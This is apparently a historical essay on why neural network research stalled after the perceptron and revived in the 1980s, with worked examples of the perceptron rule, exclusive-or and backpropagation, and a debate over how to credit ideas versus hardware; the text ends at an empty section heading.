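# Ideas or hardware: what the perceptron's fall and the 1980s revival show about crediting AI progress

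## The perceptron, its critics and its return, 1957 to 1989

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which many simple units pass signals to one another over connections whose strengths are called weights. It can learn to tell a triangle from a square without anyone writing out the rules. A trainer shows it examples, and a learning procedure changes the weights until its answers are right. Connectionism is the research programme of trying to build intelligence this way. Its rival, symbolic AI, uses explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, and it dominated AI research from the late 1960s until well into the 1980s.

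Neural networks attracted money and newspaper headlines in the United States in the late 1950s. By 1966 two of the three main American groups had given them up, and the approach did not regain a wide following until the 1980s. *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, notes that most systems now called AI are neural networks, but people still disagree about whether new ideas, faster computers or changed institutions brought the approach back. Much of the evidence comes from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), a doctoral thesis for which he interviewed participants in the United States in the autumn of 1989. They were recalling events from some twenty-five years earlier, often their own defeats and victories, so their accounts of dates and motives may be unreliable.

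### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt was a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and the US Office of Naval Research funded his project. His laboratory reports on the perceptron began in 1957. A year later, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented the idea to psychologists as a theory of memory. Rosenblatt described one view in which the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed, which anyone with the code could in principle read back. He adopted another view, which he called "connectionist", in which the brain keeps no images, only new or altered connections that make some responses more likely than others.

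A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units detect light on a small artificial retina, association units each take signals from a scattered set of sensory units, and response units take signals from the association units and give the answer. The Mark I, a room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's group built in Buffalo in the late 1950s, had 400 sensory units, 512 association units and eight response units. Its designers wired the sensory units to the association units at random and left that wiring fixed. Only the weights on the connections from the association units to the response units could change, and electric motors changed them by turning potentiometers (variable resistors).

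The word "layer" is confusing in this literature because writers use it to count different things. Writers today count layers of adjustable weights, so they call the perceptron a single-layer network and reserve "multilayer" for networks with two or more such layers. Rosenblatt counted layers of units. What he called a "four-layer" perceptron has two sets of association units between the retina and the response, and it may have only one layer of adjustable weights.

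A response unit does a simple sum. It multiplies each input *v* (0 or 1) by the weight *w* on that connection, adds the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

output = 1 if *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

In the 1958 paper, training meant strengthening whichever association units were active when the trainer reinforced a response. The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule dates from 1960, and it works by correcting errors. The trainer shows a pattern, compares the output *o* with the target *t*, and changes each weight by

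Δ*w*ᵢ = η (*t* − *o*) *v*ᵢ

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. If the unit should have fired and did not, every weight on an active input goes up by η. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, those weights go down by η. A right answer changes nothing.

Rosenblatt also had a theorem that if any setting of the weights solves the task, this rule will reach a solution from any starting point after a finite number of corrections, provided that every example keeps recurring. In an interview that Olazaran quotes, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said that he had doubted this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not establish whether a solution exists or how many corrections are needed to reach one. Minsky and his co-author Seymour Papert later objected that a machine that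 tried every possible setting in turn would come with the same guarantee.

### Four input pairs

Whether a solution exists depends on the task, even with only two inputs. To compute AND, the unit must fire only when both inputs are on, and to compute exclusive-or, it must fire only when exactly one is on.

AND is easy to learn. A unit with a threshold of 1.5 learns it in two corrections if both weights start at 0 and η is 0.5. For the pair (1, 1), the total starts at 0, so the unit does not fire when it should, and the rule raises both weights to 0.5. The total is now 1, still below the threshold, so the rule raises both weights to 1. The total is then 2, and the unit fires. The other three pairs give totals of 0, 1 and 1, so the unit correctly does not fire for them.

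The same unit cannot learn exclusive-or, however long it is trained. To stay silent for (0, 0), it needs a threshold θ above 0. To fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs *w*₁ ≥ θ and *w*₂ ≥ θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. But to stay silent for (1, 1), it needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be less than θ, so no choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions.

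Plotted on a plane, the four pairs are the corners of a square. A single unit divides the plane with one straight line and fires on one side of it. A line can separate the corner (1, 1) from the other three, which is AND, but no line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other side. A function is linearly separable if a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface in more dimensions) can separate the inputs for which the unit should fire from the rest. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 14 are linearly separable. With four inputs, the count is 1,882 out of 65,536, or about 3 per cent.

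Adding a hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, fixes the failure. The AND unit just trained can serve as the hidden unit. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with a weight of 1 each, and the output threshold is 0.5.

| Input pair | Sum of inputs | AND (threshold 1.5) | Exclusive-or wanted | Signal from hidden unit | Total at output | Output (threshold 0.5) |
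|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

These weights work, but somebody chose them by hand. A learning procedure would have to find them from the examples, which give the right answer only for the output unit. Without a target for the hidden unit, the perceptron rule has no error with which to correct that unit's weights.

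Popular accounts tend to omit, though, that Rosenblatt's machine had association units between the retina and the response. Any association unit that happened to fire only when two particular points were lit would serve as the hidden unit for those points, without training. With enough association units, wired in enough different ways, a perceptron could represent any classification of the patterns on its retina. The open questions were how many units it would need and how much of the retina each would have to be connected to.

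### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert took up that problem in *Perceptrons* (1969). Papert was a South African mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, and the book took them about six years. They defined a perceptron as any device that adds up weighted evidence from a fixed set of simple tests and compares the total with a threshold. The tests correspond to Rosenblatt's association units. Without a limit on the tests, the definition is empty, because a single test could compute the whole answer. So they limited either the number of retinal points each test could examine or the diameter of the patch containing those points. The largest number of points that any one test examines is the perceptron's "order".

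Under these limits, some tasks need only small tests. A figure is convex unless it has two points with a gap somewhere on the line between them, so tests that each examine three points are enough, however large the retina. Parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd or even, requires at least one test that examines every point. To compute parity over its whole retina, the Mark I would have needed at least one association unit that took signals from all 400 sensory units, but each association unit could take signals from at most 40.

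The book's main example was connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof for diameter-limited machines needs only four drawings. Each shows a long figure, several times longer than the widest patch any test covers, whose left and right ends can each take two forms. In the first drawing the figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. A perceptron that classifies the first three drawings correctly must have a total that starts at or below the threshold and rises above it when either end changes alone. No test covers both ends, so when both change, the two rises add. The total is then even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

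If each of a perceptron's tests can examine only a limited number of points, the limit needed to recognise connectedness rises with the size of the retina. Minsky and Papert reported that on a 100 by 100 grid, some tests would have to examine many hundreds of points each. For certain other tasks, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially, and they calculated that no simple analogue device could store that range of weights for a retina of more than about 20 points. An ordinary serial computer, by contrast, can check connectedness with a short program and very little memory.

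All these theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. In the book, Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion, without proof, about multilayer machines. In a passage that Olazaran reproduces, they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. They allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for the multilayer case. The later quarrel over the book is largely about how much weight readers gave this judgement.

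### Exclusive-or was not news in 1969

In the popular version of the story, the 1969 book exposed exclusive-or as a flaw that Rosenblatt's followers had missed. Lehigh University's library exhibit page, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, lists exclusive-or among the primary issues the book identified and credits the critique with making neural networks unpopular for a time.

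Specialists had known about the limits of single-layer networks for years. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins reviewed the field in the *Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers*, in the same volume as a well-known paper by Minsky. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Hawkins used AND and exclusive-or as examples and called the limits extremely severe. He observed that circuits with intermediate layers could compute any function, but added that nobody had found general criteria for training those layers. Minsky and Papert also wrote that it was "perhaps generally appreciated" how few functions a single unit can compute.

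Rosenblatt also acknowledged the weaknesses. In his 1962 book he explained that the simple perceptron measured similarity by overlap on the retina, so it could not apply what it had learned about a square on the left to a square on the right that shared none of its points. He listed separating a figure from its background, a problem close to connectedness, among the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. The 1969 book added proofs that certain requirements grow with the size of the retina, so a small demonstration was little evidence of how a larger machine would perform.

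### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron in *Psychological Review*, and the Office of Naval Research announces it to the press. |
| 1960 | Rosenblatt publishes his error-correction rule. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford University publish a different rule for single-layer networks. |
| 1965–66 | Widrow's group moves to adaptive filters and antennas. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute runs out of money for its own network machine, Minos, and turns to a robot project within symbolic AI. |
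| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears. |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a sailing accident on 11 July, his 43rd birthday. |
| 1979 | Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organise a meeting at La Jolla, California, for researchers who had been working on similar lines without much contact. |
| 1982 | The physicist John Hopfield publishes a network with symmetric connections that recalls stored patterns. |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues publish the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which bring backpropagation, a method for training multilayer networks, to a wide readership. |
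| 1988 | *Perceptrons* returns in an expanded edition, in which Minsky and Papert argue that the new networks will not scale up. |

The stall in the mid-1960s came three or four years before the book was published, so it is hard to blame the book itself for the first departures. Its arguments may still have contributed, because Minsky had been disputing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Researchers who had worked on the early networks told Olazaran that many of the book's points were already having an effect by the mid-1960s.

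Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Shun-ichi Amari, Kunihiko Fukushima and Anderson all worked on neural networks in the 1970s. Rumelhart recalled that they did so mostly in isolation and out of sight of mainstream AI. Students of AI would have had little chance of hearing about them, and by the 1980s, Communications of the ACM reports, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks.

### Compute, and three meanings of credit

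Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A digital computer simulating a response unit with 512 incoming weights does 512 multiplications and 511 additions for each picture, or roughly a thousand FLOP. FLOP per second instead measures a machine's speed.

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some score on a test and a later method needs 10¹⁹, algorithms have improved tenfold on that test. This definition assumes that both methods can reach the score. A single unit can't compute exclusive-or no matter how much compute is used to train it, so the gain from adding a trainable hidden unit has no finite value on that task.

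Disputes about the perceptron shift between three senses of "credit." The plainest is priority, or who thought of something first. Widrow told Olazaran that Rosenblatt's learning rule came out in January or February 1960, that the rule he developed with Hoff followed in June, and that the two were developed independently. Rosenblatt has priority on that account.

Counterfactual credit depends on what would have happened, and when, if one factor had been missing. By this standard the same dates lead to a different conclusion, because without Rosenblatt's rule, researchers would have waited only four or five months for another way to train a single-layer network. But the two rules differ. Widrow and Hoff's rule corrects the weights in proportion to the size of the error, and backpropagation later grew out of a generalisation of it. So although their rule came second, in 1960, it may have mattered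 more than Rosenblatt's to the events of 1986.

Most counterfactuals in this history have no second inventor to test them against. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at the Office of Naval Research, called it "too easy an answer" to say that Rosenblatt would have made greater progress with more money. The familiar question of whether *Perceptrons* ended perceptron research is also counterfactual. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a later reissue, called it "the wrong question" and found it more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that network researchers had missed.

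The last sense is accounting, which divides a measured gain among the factors that produced it. Suppose a result improves as much as it would have with 1,000 times the compute, and that hardware contributed a factor of 100 and algorithms a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, hardware gets two-thirds of the credit and algorithms one-third. This split is reliable only if each factor would have brought the same gain without the other. It also does not show who had the idea or how soon someone else would have had it.

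Explanations of the revival differ over what was missing in the 1960s. Those who credit ideas say the field had no way to train hidden units and recovered once backpropagation provided one. Others say the computers of the 1960s were too slow for networks large enough to be interesting. Olazaran argues that funding, reputation and alliances decided whose reading of the evidence prevailed. Some doubt that anyone can credit ideas and hardware separately, because neither was much use until the other arrived.

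## The view that a missing training method held neural networks back

The simplest explanation of the gap between the 1960s and the 1980s is that nobody could train a hidden unit. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations*, a section of an online textbook, attributes the rebirth of the 1980s to "the discovery of a solution" to this problem. The University of Houston's *Backpropagation*, a radio essay for a general audience, says of early networks that "nobody knew how to teach them efficiently." Minsky also held a version of this view. When Olazaran asked him whether a lack of funding had held the field back in the early 1960s, he answered that "there were no good ideas."

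### Three groups and one obstacle

Rosenblatt's 1962 book lists fifteen open problems. One was to find an efficient way to reinforce "preterminal connections", his term for all the connections before the last set. Another was to work out how quickly learning would converge in adaptive "four-layer" perceptrons (he counted layers of units). He called the convergence question theoretical. For the reinforcement scheme, he recommended starting with simulations and hoped a theory would follow. Olazaran takes this to mean that Rosenblatt did not expect bigger machines or more powerful simulations to solve either problem by themselves.

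Rosenblatt had already tried what he called a "back-propagating error correction procedure". It took the errors at the response units and used rules of thumb to assign errors to the association units behind them. He found that learning became unstable if the earlier connections changed too readily, and he wrote that nobody had a quantitative theory of such systems.

Widrow's group at Stanford worked on a machine called Madaline, in which several trainable units fed a fixed output unit that took a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the training rule corrected the units on the wrong side whose sums were closest to the threshold, since they needed the smallest change. The rule depended on the second layer staying fixed, because the group then knew how a changed vote would affect the output. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for adjusting both layers and reported success with three units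 in the first layer and one in the second. But the procedure was not guaranteed to work, and the group never developed a general rule from it. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he told Olazaran, and he thought that this failure, if anything, was why he stopped working on neural networks.

At the Stanford Research Institute, Rosen's group had the same trouble with Minos, which also combined the votes of several trainable units. His colleague Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient way to train the units and the strengths of their votes together. Rosen remembered this as the "most critical" of the group's unsolved problems.

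Hindsight may have coloured these recollections, but Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965 all described the lack of a training method in print. It is less certain that this lack drove researchers away from neural networks. Widrow had adaptive antennas that worked, Rosen's research money was running out, and Nilsson told Olazaran that his group had become more interested in other AI techniques. Rosenblatt, who kept working on neural networks, counted training the earlier connections among the "mopping-up" jobs and thought separating a figure from its background was much harder.

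### Why all-or-nothing units are hard to train

To correct a hidden unit, a trainer needs to know whether a slightly stronger or weaker signal from it would improve the answer. A threshold unit cannot send a slightly stronger or weaker signal because it either fires or does not. A small change in a weight therefore usually has no effect, and occasionally flips the unit's output.

The derivative of a function is the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) observed that the derivative of a threshold unit is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. A trainer can't use either value to work out how far to move a weight.

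Widrow and Hoff had avoided this difficulty for a single layer. They compared the target with the weighted sum itself, before the threshold turned it into a 0 or a 1, and the sum changes smoothly with every weight. Their rule was already a form of gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. But the rule could not train a hidden unit's weights, because the unit's sum affects the answer only after passing through the unit's own threshold.

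Simply removing the thresholds does not help, because a unit that passes on its weighted sum unchanged is linear, and a chain of linear units can do no more than a single one. Doubling a signal and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Hidden units are useful only if their response is nonlinear, and gradient descent works on them only if that response is smooth. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks like a threshold with its corners rounded off, meets both conditions.

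Terrence Sejnowski, who worked with Hinton in the 1980s, told Olazaran that the two curves are very similar but that mathematically the difference is "like night to day". It is still puzzling that nobody in the 1960s made the change. Yuxi Liu's essay *backstory of backpropagation* lists some guesses at the reason, with bad luck first and then the standard model of the nerve cell, in which a cell either fires or does not. In an interview Liu quotes, Widrow said nobody knew anything about smooth units at the time. But Liu also points out that Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on perceptrons with continuous outputs and a convergence theorem for some of them.

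Both smooth units and gradient descent were in print by 1962. Rosenblatt had smooth units, Widrow had gradient descent, and the two men knew each other well enough to argue about how to wire a perceptron. Neither group combined the two ideas, which is good evidence for the view that the field lacked an idea.

### Backpropagation with six weights

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus. If a weight affects the error only through a hidden unit and then the output unit, its effect on the error is the product of the effects at each step.

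Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit, which is to learn exclusive-or. Both inputs are on, so the target is 0. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum *s* and sends on

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

This is a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1 and whose slope at any point is output × (1 − output). The example uses arbitrary starting weights and leaves out the thresholds, which a trainer would normally adjust the same way as the weights.

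| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 from A, −1 from B |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 |
| Output | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.558 |
| Slope | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.247 |
| Error signal δ | 0.197 × 1 × (−0.138) = −0.027 | 0.25 × (−1) × (−0.138) = 0.034 | (0 − 0.558) × 0.247 = −0.138 |

The forward pass fills in the first four rows of the table. The network answers 0.558 when it should answer 0. The backward pass then fills in the last row from right to left. For the output unit, the error signal is the target minus the output, multiplied by the slope:

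δ(output) = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*)

For a hidden unit that sends a signal *h* over a weight *w*, it is

δ(hidden) = *h*(1 − *h*) × *w* × δ(output)

With several output units, the trainer sums *w* × δ over all of them before multiplying by the hidden unit's slope. The resulting error signals replace the targets that hidden units lack. A's error signal is negative because A raises an answer that is already too high. B's is positive because B has a negative weight to the output unit, so a higher output from B would lower the answer.

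Each weight then changes by η × δ × (the signal on that connection), where η is the step size, as in the perceptron rule, and δ belongs to the receiving unit. With η set to 1, the weight from the first input to A changes by 1 × (−0.027) × 1 and falls from 0.5 to 0.473. Changing all six weights this way lowers the network's answer for this pair from 0.558 to 0.524. Training repeats the cycle for all four pairs until the answers are close enough.

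If A were a threshold unit that fired when its sum reached 0.5, the same change to the weight would lower its sum from 1 to 0.973. A would still fire, so the answer would not change.

Rumelhart and colleagues' backward pass also saves computation, because it gives the derivative of the error for every weight at once, with about as much calculation as one forward pass. Without it, the obvious way to find how each weight affects the error is to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network each time. For six weights, that takes seven runs, including the first. Sejnowski's NETtalk, a mid-1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights and would have needed 18,630 runs for every example.

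### Who had the mathematics

Control theorists had solved a very similar problem by about 1960. An engineer steering a vehicle to a destination needs to know how a small push now will change the total cost of the trip. The Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and others worked this out with equations that start from the final cost and run backwards in time. The calculation is essentially backpropagation, with layers in place of moments and weights in place of pushes. Yann le Cun, who developed a similar method for networks in France in 1985, later wrote that one could credit Pontryagin, among others, with discovering backpropagation.

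*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces the same calculation through chemical engineering, electronic circuit design and the study of rounding errors. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970. He wanted to know how the small errors that a computer makes at each step add up in the final result, and he did not promote his method as an efficient way to compute derivatives. He published some of the results in English only in 1976. Griewank, who works on optimisation, discovered the method for himself in 1987, a year after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described it for neural networks in *Nature*.

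So many people discovered the method independently that no one of them deserves much counterfactual credit for the mathematics. People who needed to compute derivatives efficiently tended to find the method. Network researchers of the 1960s also needed derivatives, but their threshold units had no useful ones to calculate.

Paul Werbos was the first to connect the calculation with multilayer networks in a way that would have worked. As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, he developed what he called "dynamic feedback". He told Olazaran that in 1972 he wrote a twenty-page paper on using it for pattern recognition in a multilayer perceptron. His thesis committee would not accept the topic, and his 1974 thesis instead applied the method to forecasting nationalism, with only some remarks on neural networks. The 1972 paper is known mainly from his recollection, but the thesis is on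 record, and a conference paper he gave in 1981 discusses networks of units working in parallel.

| Who | When | Purpose | Use in multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pontryagin and other control theorists | Late 1950s onwards | Steering a system at the lowest cost | None |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | Estimating rounding errors | None |
| Werbos | 1971–74 | A model of intelligence, then political forecasting | Proposed, but the first application was to forecasting |
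| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 1982–86 | Training hidden units | Trained on exclusive-or, parity and other tasks |

Liu distinguishes priority from "paternity", which belongs to the person whose version later researchers built on. In this scheme, Linnainmaa has priority only, Rumelhart has paternity only, and Werbos has both. The claim that Werbos has paternity is doubtful. Werbos believed his idea had reached the later group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart told Olazaran he had never heard of Werbos until well after the work had come out. Rumelhart and colleagues' 1985 report does credit two independent discoverers, le Cun and David Parker.

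### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

People were returning to neural networks before backpropagation became widely known. In Hopfield's 1982 network, every unit connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions. Hopfield borrowed a formula from the physics of magnetic materials to define a quantity he called the network's energy. Whenever a unit changes its state, the energy falls, so the network always settles into a stable state. If the weights make each stored pattern a stable state, the network can start from a damaged copy and recover the original. Hopfield estimated that a network of 100 units can hold about 15 patterns.

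Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, estimated that Hopfield or his early converts had personally brought in about a third of the people working in the field by the beginning of 1986. An American Institute of Physics meeting on neural networks drew 60 people in 1985, and a second drew 160 in April 1986. Yet Hopfield's network has no hidden units, and its weights come from a formula applied to the patterns it stores, so it did nothing to solve the problem that had defeated Widrow and Rosen. The new idea that attracted these recruits was therefore not the missing training method.

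The Boltzmann machine did address that problem. After hearing Hopfield speak at a meeting in Rochester, New York, in about 1982, Hinton and Sejnowski added hidden units to a network like his and made every unit fire at random, with a probability that follows the sigmoid curve. Training has two phases. First the trainer fixes the inputs and the correct outputs, lets the hidden units settle, and strengthens the connections between units that are on together. Then the trainer fixes only the inputs, lets the other units settle, and weakens the connections between units that are on together. When the network behaves the same way in both phases, the changes cancel and learning stops.

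Olazaran regards the Boltzmann machine learning algorithm as the connectionists' first solution to training hidden units, and Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski presented it as a solution in 1985. It was very slow because the network had to settle again and again. Hinton also recalled that noise swamped each correction, which was the difference between two noisy measurements. Sejnowski found backpropagation about ten times faster. But the Boltzmann machine algorithm had already trained hidden units, so it is more plausible that the field was waiting for some method of training them than for backpropagation in particular.

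### From a formula to a demonstration

Rumelhart worked out backpropagation in 1982, in San Diego, by asking how to extend Widrow and Hoff's rule to more layers. By his own account, he pretended that the units were linear, worked out the corrections and then added the sigmoids. He told Hinton, who argued that it would not work. Hinton first objected that hidden units that start out alike receive identical corrections and so stay alike. This leaves the network with the equivalent of one hidden unit, a problem that random starting weights prevent.

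He next objected that the method would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although much better weights exist elsewhere. Hinton went back to Boltzmann machines. Rumelhart also had doubts, and at a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983 he had slides ready on backpropagation but chose to talk about another method.

Hinton returned to backpropagation only after more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines. None of his students would program it, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. He tested it on a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. One input was on at a time, and the network had to turn on the matching output, so the three hidden units had to represent eight different cases. Hinton expected to see the eight binary codes from 000 to 111. The weights looked wrong, and he concluded that the method was not much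 good. Then he checked the error and found that it was zero, because the network had solved the task with a different code.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that the ability to "create useful new features" distinguishes backpropagation from earlier, simpler methods. In their 1985 report, they had claimed two main contributions. The theoretical one was an efficient way to calculate the derivatives, which others had already found. The empirical one was that local minima, which had looked like a fatal problem, did not matter in a wide variety of tasks, and nobody had shown this before for multilayer networks.

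The tests of backpropagation used mostly small tasks, and Minsky and Papert were unimpressed. One network, with four hidden units, learned parity for four inputs after seeing each of the 16 possible patterns 2,825 times. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that they could not tell whether this result was good or bad. They also pointed out that backpropagation, unlike the perceptron rule, can miss a solution that exists, and they expected the method to perform worse on larger problems.

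After training on 1,024 words, NETtalk pronounced 95 per cent of the training text correctly and 78 per cent of new text from the same speaker. The field grew quickly in these years, from about 200 neural network researchers in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to counts by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT that Olazaran reports.

### A method without users

The dates fit poorly with the view that neural networks stalled for lack of a training method. If the stall lasted from 1966 to 1986, and Werbos had a workable method for multilayer perceptrons on paper in 1972, then the lack of a method explains at most six of those twenty years. It explains none of them if the control theorists' equations count as such a method.

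Papert told Olazaran that he did not believe "the story that this field took off because of back-propagation". He said that "everybody knew hill-climbing", another name for gradient descent, and that nobody was paying attention. Papert underrates the difficulty. Widrow and Hoff were using gradient descent in 1960, but Widrow still spent years failing to train a second layer. People knew about gradient descent but did not know how to calculate the gradient for a hidden unit, let alone for thousands of weights at once.

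Someone who credits ideas can also reply that a method does not count as the decisive idea until someone has applied or demonstrated it. This is easy to accept in Linnainmaa's case, since he was working on rounding errors. It is harder to accept in the case of Werbos, who by his own account had connected the method to networks and lacked only a trained network to demonstrate it. The strongest evidence for the reply is what happened in San Diego. Rumelhart and Hinton were as well placed as anyone to see the value of backpropagation, but they largely left it alone for about two years after 1982. The poor performance of the alternatives, and then results from backpropagation, changed their minds.

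The reply can become circular, though, if a method counts as "the idea" only once people take it up, because then the revival had to wait for the idea by definition. Avoiding this requires identifying what was missing without referring to the revival. The best candidate is the finding that gradient descent in a multilayer network usually reaches a good solution instead of getting stuck. When Werbos visited Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky expected it to get stuck, and Hinton expected the same in 1982. Nobody had a theory that could settle the question, so people had to train networks to find out, which took computer time.

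## The view that computers were too slow

Computer time was scarce and expensive in the 1960s. Some people conclude that the early network researchers had roughly the right approach but lacked machines fast enough to prove it. Minsky, a critic of perceptrons, gave this view some support when he told Olazaran that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions and that in 1970 the computers were "perhaps too slow and expensive to do it".

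When Minsky explained why he had not considered Werbos's idea practical, Olazaran asked whether he meant the cost of computing. Minsky said yes, but also raised his old worry about local minima. He still thought that backpropagation "cannot learn anything difficult". So he was arguing only that slow computers were one of the obstacles, not that faster ones would have rescued neural networks.

Minsky had run into the problem of size himself. In 1951 he built a learning machine called SNARC, with about 40 artificial neurons. He recalled in Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile of him in *The New Yorker* that he gave up on the approach after deciding that either it was a bad idea or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build a machine like that.

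The argument for hardware is based on how quickly the computation needed for training grows. That computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples times the number of passes through them. If each becomes ten times larger, training takes a thousand times more computation. Researchers with slow machines can therefore train only small networks on small tasks, and if networks become impressive only when they are large, every experiment they can run will look discouraging.

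### One component for every weight

The groups of the early 1960s put much of their effort into building networks as physical machines, in which every adjustable weight needed its own component. The Mark I, with its motor-driven potentiometers, already filled a room. Rosenblatt wrote in his 1962 book, in a passage Olazaran quotes, that larger machines would need an adjustable weight that could be mass-produced cheaply and an inexpensive way to wire everything together. He called the Mark I's motors and patch panel "intolerable solutions for very large systems".

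Widrow and Hoff's answer was the memistor, a resistor about a centimetre long in a bath of plating solution. A current deposited metal on the resistor or stripped metal off, which changed its resistance. Their largest machine of this kind had 1,000 weights.

Rosenblatt also toured the country looking for engineers who could make a better component. Around 1959 he arrived uninvited at the Stanford Research Institute, where Rosen and his colleague Ted Brain took up the problem. They rejected electroplating because it seemed unlikely to be stable enough at a low cost. Brain instead used multi-hole magnetic cores, which could hold many stable levels.

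Their machine, Minos II, received a picture through 100 lenses. Each lens projected a copy of the picture onto a photographic mask that let through one kind of feature, and a photocell behind the mask signaled whether enough light had passed. Each of the 66 trainable units received all 100 signals, which required 6,600 weights. In one test the group trained the machine on 75 slides of military map symbols, with five versions of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five errors per pass. Then the projector broke down, and the group stopped the training.

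*Programming Paradigms*, a monthly computing column, counts Minos II among the "remarkable successes" in early neural networks. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete to judge the machine's performance properly and thought the results were not very encouraging. The map test supports Olazaran's view, since the group scored the machine only on slides it had trained on.

Rosenblatt's next machine was Tobermory, which his group at Cornell University designed to recognise speech. *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963) describes how it worked. Forty-five filters split the sound by pitch. Forty amplifiers compared the strengths of pairs of signals, and each had two outputs, one for a positive difference and one for a negative. Each of these 80 yes-or-no signals passed down a chain of 20 delays, which gave the machine 1,600 bits describing up to two seconds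 of sound. Those bits fed 1,000 association units, which were connected to 12 response units by 12,000 adjustable weights. Nagy called this a four-layer perceptron, in Rosenblatt's sense of "layer", but it had only one layer of adjustable weights.

The finished machine could tell apart any chosen pair of spoken syllables, according to the Cornell Cognitive Systems Research Program's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which Rosenblatt submitted in March 1971. It worked with a variety of speakers, and reasonably well with new ones. But it took from 1961 to 1967 to build, and by then digital computers could simulate perceptrons faster than purpose-built machines could run them.

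| Network | Period | How it stored its weights | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I | Late 1950s | Motor-driven potentiometers | 512 |
| Widrow's largest Madaline | Early 1960s | Memistors | 1,000 |
| Minos II | Early 1960s | Magnetic cores with several holes | 6,600 |
| Tobermory | 1961–67 | Tape-wound magnetic cores | 12,000 |
| NETtalk | Mid-1980s | Numbers in a digital computer | 18,629 |

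NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, had only about one and a half times as many weights as Tobermory, so the number of weights cannot be what 1960s hardware lacked. However, NETtalk's weights were in two trainable layers, and its makers could change its design by editing a program. The hardware explanation is more plausible if it is about speed and convenience, which limited how many corrections researchers could make and how many designs they could try.

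A bigger machine did not always do better, either. Widrow told Olazaran that he once took one of his suitcase-sized machines to Cornell and trained it on a small problem in front of Rosenblatt and his students. They tried the same problem on the Mark I and "had a hell of a time". Widrow blamed the random wiring, which he said broke up any structure in the pattern. He was a rival criticizing Rosenblatt's design, but if he was right, the Mark I struggled that day because of a bad idea rather than a shortage of hardware.

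### Simulation and the digital computer

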